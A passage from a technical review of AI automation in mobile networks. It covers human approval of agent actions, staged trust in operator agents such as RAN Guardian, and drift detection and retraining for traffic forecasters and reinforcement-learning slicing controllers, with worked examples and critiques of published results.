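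If a wrong change to the core network would disrupt a million customers for 30 minutes, review prevents an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × 30 million = 240,000 customer-minutes of disruption. Even if 10,000 customers have poor service during the same five-minute wait, that adds up to only 50,000 customer-minutes, so requiring approval is clearly worthwhile.

An operator could estimate these quantities from its own records of overrides, wrong actions and reversals. Deutsche Telekom's releases and fact sheets on RAN Guardian and MINDR do not give these figures, although at least the reversals should be easy to count from the agents' logs.

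### Earning trust in stages

Other operators also want to hand over control gradually. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet, a vice president at the French operator Orange, describes a progression in which agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries and finally coordinate work across the network. In his view, operators have to earn trust and show business value at each step. RAN Guardian seems to be at the third step because its list of actions is finite, while MINDR is an attempt at the fourth.

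The industry association TM Forum measures the same progression on a numbered scale, which ends with fully autonomous networks at Level 5. At Level 4, AI takes over decisions in specific scenarios, and Developing Telecoms' coverage of TM Forum's 2026 event describes this level as already a reality. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report from an alliance of operators, places today's automation at Level 2 or 3. Both can be right, since an operator may automate one task fully and leave most of its network at a lower level. According to NGMN, the requirements for reaching Level 4 include practical controls for people in or on the loop, auditable records and testing in digital twins.

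Much of the discussion in 2026 was about whether operators can prove what their agents do. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy an operator can safely grant if it cannot prove what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. Telefónica's global security director for networks lists similar conditions in TM Forum's *If you cannot trust the agent you cannot scale autonomy*, and adds that operators must be able to verify which agent is acting. TM Forum's chief executive told the 2026 event that 72 percent of enterprises claim high trust in their agents, but only 18 percent can support this with evidence fit for a regulator. Those figures are for enterprises in general and may differ for network operators.

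Such evidence can establish that an agent followed its rules, but even a perfect audit trail may record an authorized action that was a mistake. Before moving an agent up a stage, an operator also needs to know how often it is wrong, which takes a surprisingly long record.

If RAN Guardian's true error rate were 3 percent, the chance that its first 100 actions would all be correct would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. 100 correct actions in the first month would therefore be just enough to rule out a 3 percent error rate with the usual 95 percent confidence. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 correct actions in a row, or 30 months at the same pace.

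The system is unlikely to stay the same for that long. In RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network operations*, Arash Ashouriha, who leads technology innovation at the company, expects new capabilities every six to nine months. Each upgrade makes the earlier record less relevant. Deutsche Telekom is also taking RAN Guardian to the Czech Republic and Croatia, which will produce more data, but success at German Christmas markets is limited evidence of how the system will handle August crowds on the Croatian coast.

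### When approval becomes routine

Human approval may offer less protection than it appears to. If recommendations are almost always right, engineers learn that checking them is a waste of time and start approving them automatically. Suppose two recommendations in 1,000 are wrong and an engineer sees 20 a day. The engineer will see a wrong one about every 25 working days, and approving everything without reading it will be right 99.8 percent of the time.

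In the core-network example, approval was worthwhile because reviewers caught 80 percent of wrong recommendations. If repetitive reviewing lowers that to 10 percent, the average saving falls from 240,000 to 30,000 customer-minutes, which is less than the 50,000 lost while waiting for approval. Approval would then slow repairs and provide very little protection, and the approver would take the blame for mistakes that the repetitive work made hard to notice.

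Requiring approval only for critical changes helps, because engineers get fewer requests and have more reason to take each one seriously. But they also get less practice, and a person who sees one core-network proposal a month may not know what a bad one looks like. Operators could measure q directly by mixing deliberately faulty proposals into the queue, blocking them from reaching the network, and counting how many the reviewers reject. They could also ask an engineer to diagnose the fault before seeing the agent's answer, though this would make the wait longer.

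Human approval still matters because a person who signs off on a change can be held responsible for it, and the law may require human oversight whatever the error rate. But override rates are hard to interpret. If engineers reject one recommendation in 1,000, the system may be excellent or the engineers may have stopped reading the recommendations. Counting the actions that engineers approved and later had to reverse would help to distinguish these cases.

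## Drift detection and retraining of network forecasting models

RAN Guardian searches for public events to predict where traffic will rise. Many other controllers rely on a model that forecasts traffic from past measurements. Chintapalli, Gudepu and colleagues explain in *WIP* that both Open RAN controllers can use such forecasts to reconfigure the network before demand changes.

A sensible rule can produce a bad action if the forecast is out of date. Suppose a cell has two equal carriers, and a controller switches one off whenever it expects the load to stay below 30 percent of their combined capacity. A new shopping centre raises the evening load from 25 to 45 percent, but the forecaster still predicts 25. The controller switches off one carrier, and the other has to run at 90 percent of its capacity. Engineers who checked only the switching rule would not find the fault.

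Cellular traffic patterns often change. In *Multi-Grained Spatial-Temporal Feature Complementarity for Accurate Online Cellular Traffic Prediction*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) list holidays, moving crowds and new infrastructure among the causes. They also found that traffic peaks can build up within minutes and rarely line up with those of the day before. Overloaded base stations pass traffic to their neighbours, so a surge in one cell soon affects the forecasts for others.

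### Four years of drift in a US network

*LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021) studied how forecast accuracy changed over time in the 4G network of a large US operator. Three of the researchers worked at Verizon. The team added more data before the final version appeared in 2023, and the records run from January 2018 to March 2022. Each record contains 224 KPIs for one base station on one day. One dataset follows the same 412 base stations in and around a large city, and another grows to 898 as the operator adds sites.

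The models forecast six KPIs 180 days ahead, because operators need at least that long to plan and carry out a capacity upgrade. Engineers therefore use these forecasts to plan investments rather than to adjust a controller's settings. An error measured today comes from a forecast made half a year ago, and the operator may already have bought equipment based on that forecast.

Liu and colleagues trained models on data up to July 2018 and never updated them. The models' error in forecasting download volume jumped in April 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown, and recovered later that year. It rose again from March 2021 and peaked around January 2022. Four families of models showed the same pattern, so choosing a better algorithm would not have prevented it. Training on two weeks of data worked about as well as training on a year's, and was 18 times faster.

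Other KPIs drifted at other times. Forecasts of the peak number of users were poor in the second half of 2019 because some measurements had been missing. A drift monitor can have difficulty distinguishing a fault in data collection from a change in the network.

### How LEAF traces errors and resamples data

When the LEAF software detects drift, it ranks the KPIs by how much shuffling each one's values worsens the forecasts. It then groups KPIs that rise and fall together and picks the most influential one from each group. For each KPI it picks, it sorts the records into bins by that KPI's value and calculates the forecast error in each bin.

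After an alarm in early 2022, past download volume was the most influential KPI. For volumes between 0.6 and 1.3 million Mb, errors were more than ten times as large as in the training data. The training data had no examples above 1.5 million Mb. The largest errors came mostly from suburban base stations, where people had changed their movements after the winter break.

A second chart shows whether the forecasts were too high or too low. Between March and November 2020, the model overestimated traffic at busy sites, probably because people at home were using fixed broadband. An operator who trusted these forecasts might have built unnecessary capacity. The charts show where a model fails, but engineers need outside knowledge, such as the date of a lockdown, to work out why.

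LEAF then replaces some old training records with records from the bins with large errors, drawing on all the data collected so far. For erratic KPIs, the chance of selecting a record rises with the cube of the error in its bin, so a record from a bin with twice the error is eight times as likely to be selected.

The table shows the change in average error relative to a model that was never retrained, for one model type and the 412 fixed base stations. The number of retrainings is in brackets.

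| KPI | Every 30 days | After each alarm | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download volume | −29.6% (39) | −31.8% (27) | −32.7% (28) |
| Peak active users | −44.9% (39) | −35.1% (25) | −46.6% (35) |
| Dropped calls | +2.4% (39) | −4.2% (17) | −3.6% (9) |
| Gaps in voice calls | +3.4% (39) | +44.6% (17) | −6.2% (19) |

For download volume, most of the improvement came from retraining itself, and LEAF's resampling added less than one percentage point to what plain retraining after each alarm achieved. The resampling helped most with gaps in voice calls, where plain retraining made the forecasts much worse. Liu and colleagues report that LEAF reduced the number of retrainings by up to 76.9 percent. That figure comes from dropped calls, where LEAF retrained nine times instead of 39 but reduced the error by only 3.6 percent.

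The paper's claim that LEAF "consistently outperforms" the alternatives goes too far. In the growing network, the basic version did worse than plain alarms on four of the six KPIs. A version that used more groups of KPIs did better than plain alarms on five, but Liu and colleagues report whichever number of groups worked best for each KPI, which an operator would not know in advance. The results for erratic KPIs also seem fragile. Retraining every 90 days raised the error for voice gaps by 42 percent in one comparison but lowered it by 3 percent in another, apparently with the same model and data.

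### Testing forecast errors and inputs

LEAF's alarm uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of values, here older and more recent forecast errors. Let F_old(t) be the share of older errors no larger than t, and define F_new(t) in the same way for recent ones. The test measures the largest gap between the two,

D = max |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|.

With n older and m recent errors, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed is roughly

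p ≈ 2 · exp(−2D² · nm/(n + m)).

Suppose D is 0.3. With 30 errors in each set, p is about 0.13, which is above the usual limit of 0.05, so the test raises no alarm. With 100 in each set, p is about 0.0002 and the test raises an alarm. But if the network produces one error value a day, the operator has to wait another 70 days to get from 30 errors to 100.

A looser limit gives earlier alarms but more false ones. At 0.05, 5 percent of tests raise an alarm when nothing has changed, so testing 412 base stations separately every day would produce about 20 false alarms a day. A limit of 0.001 would cut that to fewer than one, but a real change would have to be larger or last longer before the test detected it. The formula assumes the values are independent. Forecast errors often follow a weekly pattern, so the test may raise an alarm just because a short window contains a weekend.

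Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) lengthens its window while the data are stable and drops the older part when the averages of the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain. It can therefore detect a large change after a few measurements but needs more to detect a small one. Liu and colleagues tried ADWIN and four other detectors, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov version worked best on their forecast errors. They had no record of when drift had occurred, so they checked the alarms against known events such as the lockdown.

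Tests on errors have to wait for the outcome, which takes ten minutes for a ten-minute forecast and half a year for LEAF's. Tests on inputs can run immediately. Tziouvaras and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on inputs together with the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of old and new values that fall into bin i. A result below 0.1 counts as no significant difference. Suppose a cell's load used to be light in 50 percent of hours, medium in 30 percent and heavy in 20 percent, and the shares are now 40, 30 and 30. The index is only 0.06, although the number of hours with heavy load has grown by half. Input tests can also fail in the other direction and raise an alarm over a change that does no harm to the forecasts.

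In *AIEuroLens*, Fentazi, Hassani and colleagues show the same trade-off using mobile traffic data from Milan with artificial drift added. A high alarm threshold left the drift undetected, and a low one triggered false alarms on noise. They also describe "blips", temporary anomalies to which a model should not adapt. A blip and the start of a lasting change can look identical on the first day, so no threshold can separate them without more data.

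### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly retraining with retraining after an alarm. Its data cover about nine months of processor and memory use on eight machines at ING, a Dutch bank. ING forecasts each of the 16 series two weeks ahead to provide enough computing capacity.

The detector used only the series themselves. It compared eight statistical features, such as variance, between the latest two weeks and an eight-week reference period. If it raised an alarm, the researchers retrained the model at the end of that week. This reduced the number of retrainings by 50 to 67 percent. Compared with monthly retraining, the forecast error was lower for seven series, higher for eight and unchanged for one. All but one of the differences were below 7 percent.

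The exception was memory use on one machine, where the error was 19 percent higher. Data from this machine changed suddenly and often, but only for short periods. After each alarm, the detector paused to collect a new reference period and missed the changes that followed. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest keeping scheduled retraining for such series and using alarms for the rest. Mobile traffic is bursty, so a telecoms operator might find that many of its cells need scheduled retraining.

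Retraining after an alarm also depends on when staff are available. At ING, a data scientist must check a retrained model before it goes live, so the researchers did not retrain immediately after each alarm. A network operator with thousands of forecasting models would have a similar backlog of checks, and retraining less often would leave more time for each one.

A correct alarm does not guarantee that retraining will help. Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, tested several retraining policies on eight public datasets, none of them from telecoms. On electricity use, with the simplest of three forecasting models, Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarms triggered 50 retrainings, but the error was 0.1963, the same as with no retraining. On exchange rates, 13 retrainings triggered by the same kind of alarm cut the error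 from 0.0888 to 0.0785.

Kwak and colleagues' method, PILOT, trains a small neural network to predict from recent errors whether the average error will be higher in the next 48 hours than in the last 48. It had the best average rank with all three forecasting models. But it predicts whether an unchanged model will get worse, not whether retraining would improve it. For example, PILOT may correctly predict larger errors during a two-day festival even though a retrained model would be ready too late to help.

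### Drift handling in Open RAN

Chintapalli and colleagues, a team that included researchers at the Indian Institutes of Technology, proposed a system that automatically chooses how to respond to drift. It retrains the forecaster after a sudden or gradual change, and switches to a model it has already trained if the error grows steadily or an old pattern returns. Switching avoids training time, but the system must still detect the drift, choose a model and transfer it. The team's experiments assumed that the replacement was ready and that these steps took negligible time, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

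Gani, Dhruv and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, demonstrate a similar rule on an Open RAN testbed. The testbed has a core network, one base station and one emulated phone, linked by software instead of radio. A neural network forecasts the phone's throughput from measurements taken every second. A monitor divides the measurements into windows, calculates the forecast error in each and reports drift when the error exceeds a threshold in consecutive windows.

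The demonstration starts with traffic at a constant rate. When the rate begins to climb steadily, the error rises from window to window and the system swaps in a model from its catalogue. When the traffic changes to bursts, the error jumps and the system retrains. A swap takes about half a second, but detection probably takes much longer because the monitor uses five windows of size five. If each window holds five measurements and the windows do not overlap, they take 25 seconds to fill.

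Gani and colleagues report a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 1.0. If these scores describe the drift alarms, the system detected every change and about one alarm in 47 was false. However, they do not report how many changes there were or how a rival detector performed, and artificial traffic from one phone is an easy test. The rule also retrains after sudden changes, so in a live network it may respond to a brief surge that ends before training finishes.

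ADORN, by Subudhi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the demonstration, uses reinforcement learning to decide when retraining is worthwhile. It has eight forecasters, each for traffic with a particular mean and variance. For each stretch of traffic, an agent decides whether to retrain the matching forecaster. The other seven stay unchanged, so new data on heavy traffic cannot worsen the forecasts for light traffic. The traffic comes from Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator.

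The 25 percent error limit defines drift, and the agent learns how to respond. At an error of 35 percent, which is 0.10 over the limit, the agent gains 300 × 0.10 + 50 = 80 points for retraining and loses 500 × 0.10 + 50 = 100 points for doing nothing. At an error of 20 percent, which is 0.05 under the limit, it loses 200 × 0.05 + 50 = 60 points for retraining and gains 100 × 0.05 + 20 = 25 points for doing nothing.

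Subudhi and colleagues trained the agent for 300 episodes of eight decisions each and compared it with two simple policies.

| Policy | Retrainings per episode | Average error late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrain | 8 | 15–16% |
| Decide at random | About 4 | 18–19% |
| ADORN | 1–3 | 17–18% |

ADORN retrained far less often than the policy that always retrained, but was about two percentage points less accurate. Even random decisions kept the average error well below the limit, so the task seems to have been fairly easy. The comparison also lacks an obvious baseline, a rule that retrains whenever the error exceeds 25 percent. ADORN calculates this error before the agent acts, and the rule would choose the action with the higher reward every time. Without that baseline, the experiment cannot show that reinforcement learning adds anything. The agent would also have trouble with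 traffic unlike any of its eight states, as Subudhi and colleagues acknowledge.

### What retraining can break

Retraining soon after a temporary event can distort a model's forecasts. Suppose a festival raises traffic in a rural cell for five days, and the operator then retrains on the latest 14 days. More than a third of the training data comes from the festival, so the new model may overestimate demand for weeks afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that newer training data did not always produce better forecasts, because traffic sometimes returned to an earlier pattern. Engineers can exclude the festival from the data, but the model will then lack the data it needs to forecast next year's. It is safer to keep the old model and compare the two on ordinary weeks before releasing the new one.

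Even a more accurate forecaster can cause problems if people or other software have adapted to the old one. If the old model usually overestimated demand by 10 percent, engineers may have learned to reserve 10 percent less capacity than it suggested. If they keep doing this after retraining removes the error, the network will run short of capacity. A learned controller may have been trained to make the same correction, so retraining the forecaster can make the controller's policy unsuitable even though the policy has not changed. Retraining can also make existing explanations of the model outdated.

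Engineers also need to know which model is running. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) says that when the model, the computer that runs it and the radio equipment come from different suppliers, the operator has to check which version is in use after an update or rollback.

An operator can avoid some of these problems by correcting the forecasts and leaving the model alone. Sengendo, Bettouche and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting*, add a correction based on recent errors,

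u = K_p · e + K_i · Σe + K_d · Δe,

where e is the latest error (actual minus forecast traffic), Σe is the sum of past errors and Δe is the change since the previous one. The three constants determine how strongly each term affects the forecast. In tests on Milan traffic with artificial drift, the correction reduced the average error by up to 30 percent for one forecasting model and up to 13 percent for another.

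This method can also overcorrect for a festival, because the accumulated errors keep pushing the forecast up after the crowd has gone. But engineers can reset the accumulated errors much more easily than they can undo retraining. They should also monitor the uncorrected forecasts, since a good correction can hide how far the underlying model has drifted.

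## A composite drift index for network-slicing controllers

A controller that divides radio capacity has no forecast error to monitor, so operators must look for drift in indirect signals. *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, 2026) combines three such signals into one number, the Composite Drift Index. DRL is deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network. All the paper's results come from simulation.

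### The controller and its reward

Network slicing divides one physical network into several logical ones, or slices, each with its own SLA. Ameur and colleagues studied a controller that allocates resource blocks among three slices, which carry the same types of traffic as in *SymbXRL*: broadband, sensor and low-delay.

The state consists of the traffic load, the current allocation, the data waiting in buffers, delay, throughput and SLA violations. The action is the number of blocks for each slice. Every slice has a guaranteed minimum and a maximum, so the controller cannot starve one slice to feed another. The reward is

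R = 0.6 · Q + 0.3 · E − 0.1 · P.

Q is the sum of the weights of the slices whose SLA the controller meets. The weights are 0.5 for low delay, 0.3 for broadband and 0.2 for sensors. E is total throughput divided by the number of blocks in use, and P grows as delays exceed their limits.

Missing only the low-delay target lowers the score by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, plus whatever P adds. Raising E by one unit raises it by 0.30. Ameur and colleagues give no units for E, so it is unclear whether one unit is a small or a very large improvement. If it is small, the controller could miss the low-delay target and still score well.

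### How far the KPIs have moved

One signal compares current KPIs with a reference recorded late in training, after the controller had settled. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((k − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (k − μ)),

where k is the list of current KPIs, μ holds their reference means, and Σ is the reference covariance matrix, which describes how much each KPI varies and which ones vary together.

Suppose a slice's throughput averages 100 Mbit/s with a standard deviation of 10, and its delay averages 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 2. Their correlation is −0.8, so throughput usually falls when delay rises. A reading of 110 Mbit/s and 18 milliseconds fits this pattern, and its distance is about 1.1. A reading of 110 Mbit/s and 22 milliseconds is just as far from both averages, so separate limits on throughput and delay would treat the two readings alike, but its distance is about 3.2 because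 the two KPIs rarely rise together.

Ameur and colleagues then rescale the distance to a range of 0 to 1 to get the score D_KPI. The distance has no sign, so unusually good service raises the score as much as unusually bad service.

### How far behaviour has moved

Another signal compares how often each combination of state and action occurs now with how often it occurred in the reference period. If P and Q are the two distributions and M = (P + Q)/2 is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

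JS = ½ Σ P · ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · ln(Q/M),

and the score D_SA is its square root. The population stability index, which operators can use on a forecaster's inputs, becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not in the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence does not, because M is above zero wherever P or Q is.

For example, if the controller's decisions fall into three groups whose shares change from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 20, 30 and 50 percent, the divergence is about 0.066 and the score is about 0.26. With natural logarithms, the maximum score is √(ln 2), or about 0.83, which occurs when no group appears in both periods.

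This score depends on the traffic as well as the policy, although Ameur and colleagues describe it as a measure of shifts in the policy's behaviour. The share of a state-action pair is P(s) · π(a|s). If nobody has retrained the policy, π(a|s) is unchanged, and any rise in the score comes from the network visiting different states. An ordinary evening peak could raise the score if the reference data came from quieter hours.

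The distributions are also hard to estimate. If the controller records its six kinds of measurement for each slice, a state and an action together contain 21 numbers. Splitting each number into just "high" and "low" gives 2²¹ (about two million) combinations, but the main experiment's plots cover only 10,000 steps. The researchers must have grouped the data much more coarsely, but they do not explain how, and the grouping determines what kinds of change the score can detect.

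### How much evidence the controller has

The remaining signal is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Its counterpart, *aleatoric uncertainty*, comes from randomness that more data would not remove.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, showed why a neural network's ordinary output probabilities are a poor guide to its uncertainty. As they gradually rotated an image of the digit 1, a standard neural network misclassified it as a 2 and then as a 5, with high probability each time. They also trained an evidential network, which outputs an amount of evidence for each option. Its uncertainty rose sharply once the rotation passed about 50 degrees.

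For a controller with K possible actions, the calculation is

αᵢ = (evidence for action i) + 1, S = α₁ + … + α_K, pᵢ = αᵢ/S, U = K/S,

where pᵢ is the probability of action i and U is the epistemic uncertainty. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of probabilities. With no evidence at all, S equals K and U is 1. The table shows three invented states for a controller with four actions.

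| Evidence for the four actions | S | Highest probability | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 0, 0, 0 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.8 |

In the middle row, the controller has enough data to rate all four actions as equally good. An engineer who looked only at the highest probability would worry most about that state, but the bottom row is the one where the controller has too little data to support its choice.

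The slicing controller chooses amounts instead of picking from a list, so the experiment needed another formula. Its network outputs the parameters of a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, and Ameur and colleagues calculate epistemic uncertainty as β/(α − 1), where α and β describe the spread of outcomes. This appears to be a mistake. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, the work they cite for the method, derive

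aleatoric = β/(α − 1), epistemic = β/(ν(α − 1)),

where ν is roughly the number of observations that support the predicted average. With β = 4 and α = 3, the EURECOM formula gives 2 whether ν is 1 or 20. The epistemic formula gives 2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

If the team's code follows the published formula, the experiment measured noise in the outcomes rather than gaps in what the controller had learned. The signal can still react to a simulated drift, but it would also react to familiar traffic that had just become burstier.

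The correct formula would have limits too. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) analysed a wide class of evidential classifiers and found that their uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited training data. They concluded that such methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. That is enough for a drift alarm, but uncertainty that stays high after retraining does not necessarily mean that a controller needs more data.

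### The index and its trigger

The index at step t is

D_t = ⅓ · D_KPI + ⅓ · D_SA + ⅓ · I · D_U.

D_U is the gap between the average uncertainty over recently visited states and its reference level, again rescaled. The trigger I is 1 if D_KPI or D_SA exceeds its own threshold, and also at every T-th step. Otherwise it is 0 and uncertainty does not count. The two thresholds adapt to recent scores,

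τ = mean + k · standard deviation,

and engineers set the sensitivity k. The system declares drift when D_t exceeds a separate threshold for the whole index.

Suppose the KPI score is 0.6, the state-action score is 0.3 and the third score is 0.5. Recent KPI scores averaged 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so with k = 2 the KPI threshold is 0.65. The state-action threshold is 0.4, so neither score activates the trigger. At a scheduled check, the index is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.47. One step later, without the third score, it is (0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.30. If the alarm threshold is 0.4, the same network state counts as drift at the check and as normal one step later. With T = 50, the index would raise an alarm once every 50 steps.

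Dividing by the number of signals in use would largely fix this, since the index would then be 0.47 with the trigger on and 0.45 with it off. Counting uncertainty at every step would be even simpler. The published algorithm already calculates it at every step, so the trigger saves no computing time.

The adaptive thresholds can also turn the trigger off during a long drift. If the KPI score jumps to about 0.6 and stays there, the recent average climbs to the same level and the threshold rises above the score. From then on, uncertainty counts only at scheduled checks, unless the state-action score is above its own threshold.

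Averaging can also hide a problem that appears in only one score. If the KPI score reaches its maximum of 1 while the other two stay at 0, the index is only 0.33, below the 0.4 alarm threshold. This could happen when familiar inputs start to lead to worse outcomes, because the controller's uncertainty may barely change. An operator would need a separate alarm for SLA violations.

The formula cannot give a value above 1 if each score stays between 0 and 1, yet the published plots show index values well above 1. The experiment must have scaled the scores differently from the description, so an engineer could not copy a threshold directly from the plots.

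### Three rival detectors

Ameur and colleagues compared the index with three detectors that other researchers had designed for reinforcement learning outside telecoms.

The "environment" detector comes from Fang and Zdun (2024), in *Detecting Environment Drift in Reinforcement Learning Using a Gaussian Process*. They train a statistical model as a surrogate that predicts the controller's actions, and raise an alarm when its predictions get worse.

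The "out-of-distribution" detector predicts the network's next state. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, train five neural networks to make this prediction from the current state and action. They draw 200 predictions from each and compare all 1,000 with the actual next state. A large error suggests that actions no longer have their usual effects, which the composite index does not check.

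The "reward" detector tests for falling rewards. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for tasks that come in repeated episodes. Their test gives more weight to the moments in an episode when rewards are usually steady. If rewards at two moments are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the steadier one gets nine times the weight. A slicing controller runs continuously, so it has no natural episodes. An operator could treat each day as an episode, but the test needs records of normal episodes. Collecting 300 of them, the number that sufficed in one of Greenberg and Mannor's tasks, would take ten months from one cell.

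### The simulated test

The team trained slicing controllers with three common algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, and exposed each to one sudden, lasting change. For all three, the index was low and stable before the change, rose above its threshold shortly afterwards and stayed high. It rose most steeply for A2C and least for DQN. The paper does not specify what changed in the simulated network or how many steps detection took, so the experiment cannot show whether an alarm would arrive in time to protect an SLA.

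The paper describes continuous actions for all three algorithms, but DQN works only with a fixed list of actions, according to *RL Algorithms* in the documentation for Stable Baselines3, the software library the team used. The researchers may have converted the block allocations into a list for DQN, but they do not mention doing so.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
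| Out-of-distribution | 0.812 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Environment | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| Reward | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.868 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of drifted readings that the detector flagged. The composite index did best on every measure. Its error rate was 9.4 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for the out-of-distribution detector.

The paper's headline claim is an accuracy improvement of "up to 23.4%", which does not match these figures. The relative gains are 11.6 percent over the out-of-distribution detector, 25.5 percent over the environment detector and 29.8 percent over the reward detector. In percentage points, they are 9.4, 18.4 and 20.8. The claim may come from an earlier version of the experiment. The most useful figure is the 9.4-point gain over the out-of-distribution detector, the best competing detector.

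It is also unclear which parts of the index produced the gain. An ablation study normally removes one component at a time and measures how much worse the system performs, but the paper's ablation section only plots the three signals next to the index.

Ameur and colleagues also report that the index correlates most strongly with the state-action score, at 0.81, against 0.72 for KPIs and 0.69 for uncertainty. They take this as evidence that most drift arises from state-action interactions. The figures are little evidence about where drift comes from, because the index is an average of the three scores and so has to correlate with each of them. Given the correlations between the scores, a plain average of three equally variable signals would correlate with them at about 0.83, 0.77 and 0.80 respectively.

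### What other tests suggest

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft landing with nine kinds of disturbance. Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a disturbed reading above a normal one, so 0.5 is chance level. Haider and colleagues' method had the best average, 0.874. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649, and a classic test that accumulates small deviations averaged 0.495.

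The benchmark did not include the composite index, and its spacecraft-landing task has little in common with sharing radio capacity. Still, it suggests that predicting the next state is a strong approach and that the Mahalanobis distance is a fairly weak signal when used alone. Gradual drift was detectable, with a best score of 0.869, but the best score was only 0.697 when observations arrived up to ten steps late. That is worrying for telecoms, where measurements often reach the controller late.

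*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes between a controller that reaches unfamiliar states and one whose environment has changed, and argues that Haider and colleagues' method cannot identify unfamiliar states as the cause of a problem. Epistemic uncertainty could, so a better composite index might keep the uncertainty signal and add a prediction of the next state.

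Live traffic would be a harder test than the one in the EURECOM experiment. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that leading detectors failed on disturbances that were correlated over time. Mobile traffic has many such correlations, since a crowd that fills a cell is usually still there five minutes later. Ameur and colleagues did not report tests on live traffic or detection results for gradual drift.

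### False alarms when drift is rare

The plots mark the alarm threshold as a 95th percentile, presumably of calm readings, since most readings from the drift period lie above it. If so, 5 percent of calm readings also exceed the threshold. At one reading per second, that is 4,320 a day, and the algorithm would start retraining after any one of them.

The comparison with the other detectors implies an even higher rate. The accuracy, precision and recall of the composite index fit together only if drift made up about 49 percent of the readings, and in that case the index flagged about 11 percent of the calm ones. (The figures for the other detectors imply somewhat different shares of drift, perhaps because the researchers averaged several runs.)

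A live network spends much less of its time in drift. If drift affected 1 percent of readings and the detector performed exactly as well as before, the share of correct alarms would be

0.01 × 0.926 / (0.01 × 0.926 + 0.99 × 0.113) ≈ 0.08.

About 92 percent of the alarms would be false, compared with 11 percent in the experiment. The index would still distinguish drift from normal operation as well as it did in the experiment, but engineers would soon stop taking its alarms seriously.

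Requiring several high readings in a row would remove many false alarms, but a busy half hour can still cause one because it raises many consecutive readings. Greenberg and Mannor address this by resampling whole episodes from the normal record and choosing a threshold that keeps false alarms below a set rate over a long period. An operator could do the same with whole days of calm index values. Mittag and colleagues used a stricter rule for Haider and colleagues' detector, setting the threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal data. Both approaches would make the index slower to react to a real change.

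### How slow drift disappears into the reference

Whenever the algorithm finds no drift, it updates all three references with current data. This lets the index adapt to harmless changes, such as a gradual increase in customers, but it can also hide harmful ones.

The paper does not give the update rule, so suppose each step moves the reference a fraction λ of the way towards the current value. If a KPI changes by v per step, the gap between the KPI and its reference settles at

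gap = v/λ.

With λ = 0.01 and a delay that rises by 0.001 milliseconds per step, the gap between the delay and the moving reference never exceeds 0.1 milliseconds. After 10,000 steps the delay has risen by 10 milliseconds, or five standard deviations in the earlier example, but it is only 0.05 standard deviations from the moving reference. The delay would have to rise 40 times as fast to open a gap of two standard deviations.

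The reference for uncertainty moves in the same way, so a controller that gradually enters unfamiliar conditions can look normal throughout. Lowering the alarm threshold would help little, because the signal has almost vanished.

Sudden drift can also contaminate the reference. With a recall of 0.926, the index misses 7.4 percent of drifted readings, which the algorithm treats as normal data. If the misses are spread evenly and λ is 0.01, the reference absorbs about half of the change within 1,000 steps. As the reference gets closer to the new conditions, the index misses more drifted readings, and the reference absorbs the change faster. Quick, successful retraining would prevent this, but slow retraining might not.

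The best protection is to keep a second, fixed reference from the day the operator validated the controller. In the example, the fixed reference would show a change of five standard deviations, while the moving one showed almost none. The fixed reference will eventually also raise an alarm over harmless growth. An engineer can then check whether the slices still meet their SLAs and decide whether to accept current conditions as the new baseline. Slow drift takes days or weeks, so the engineer has plenty of time to decide.

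### Fallback and retraining without a person

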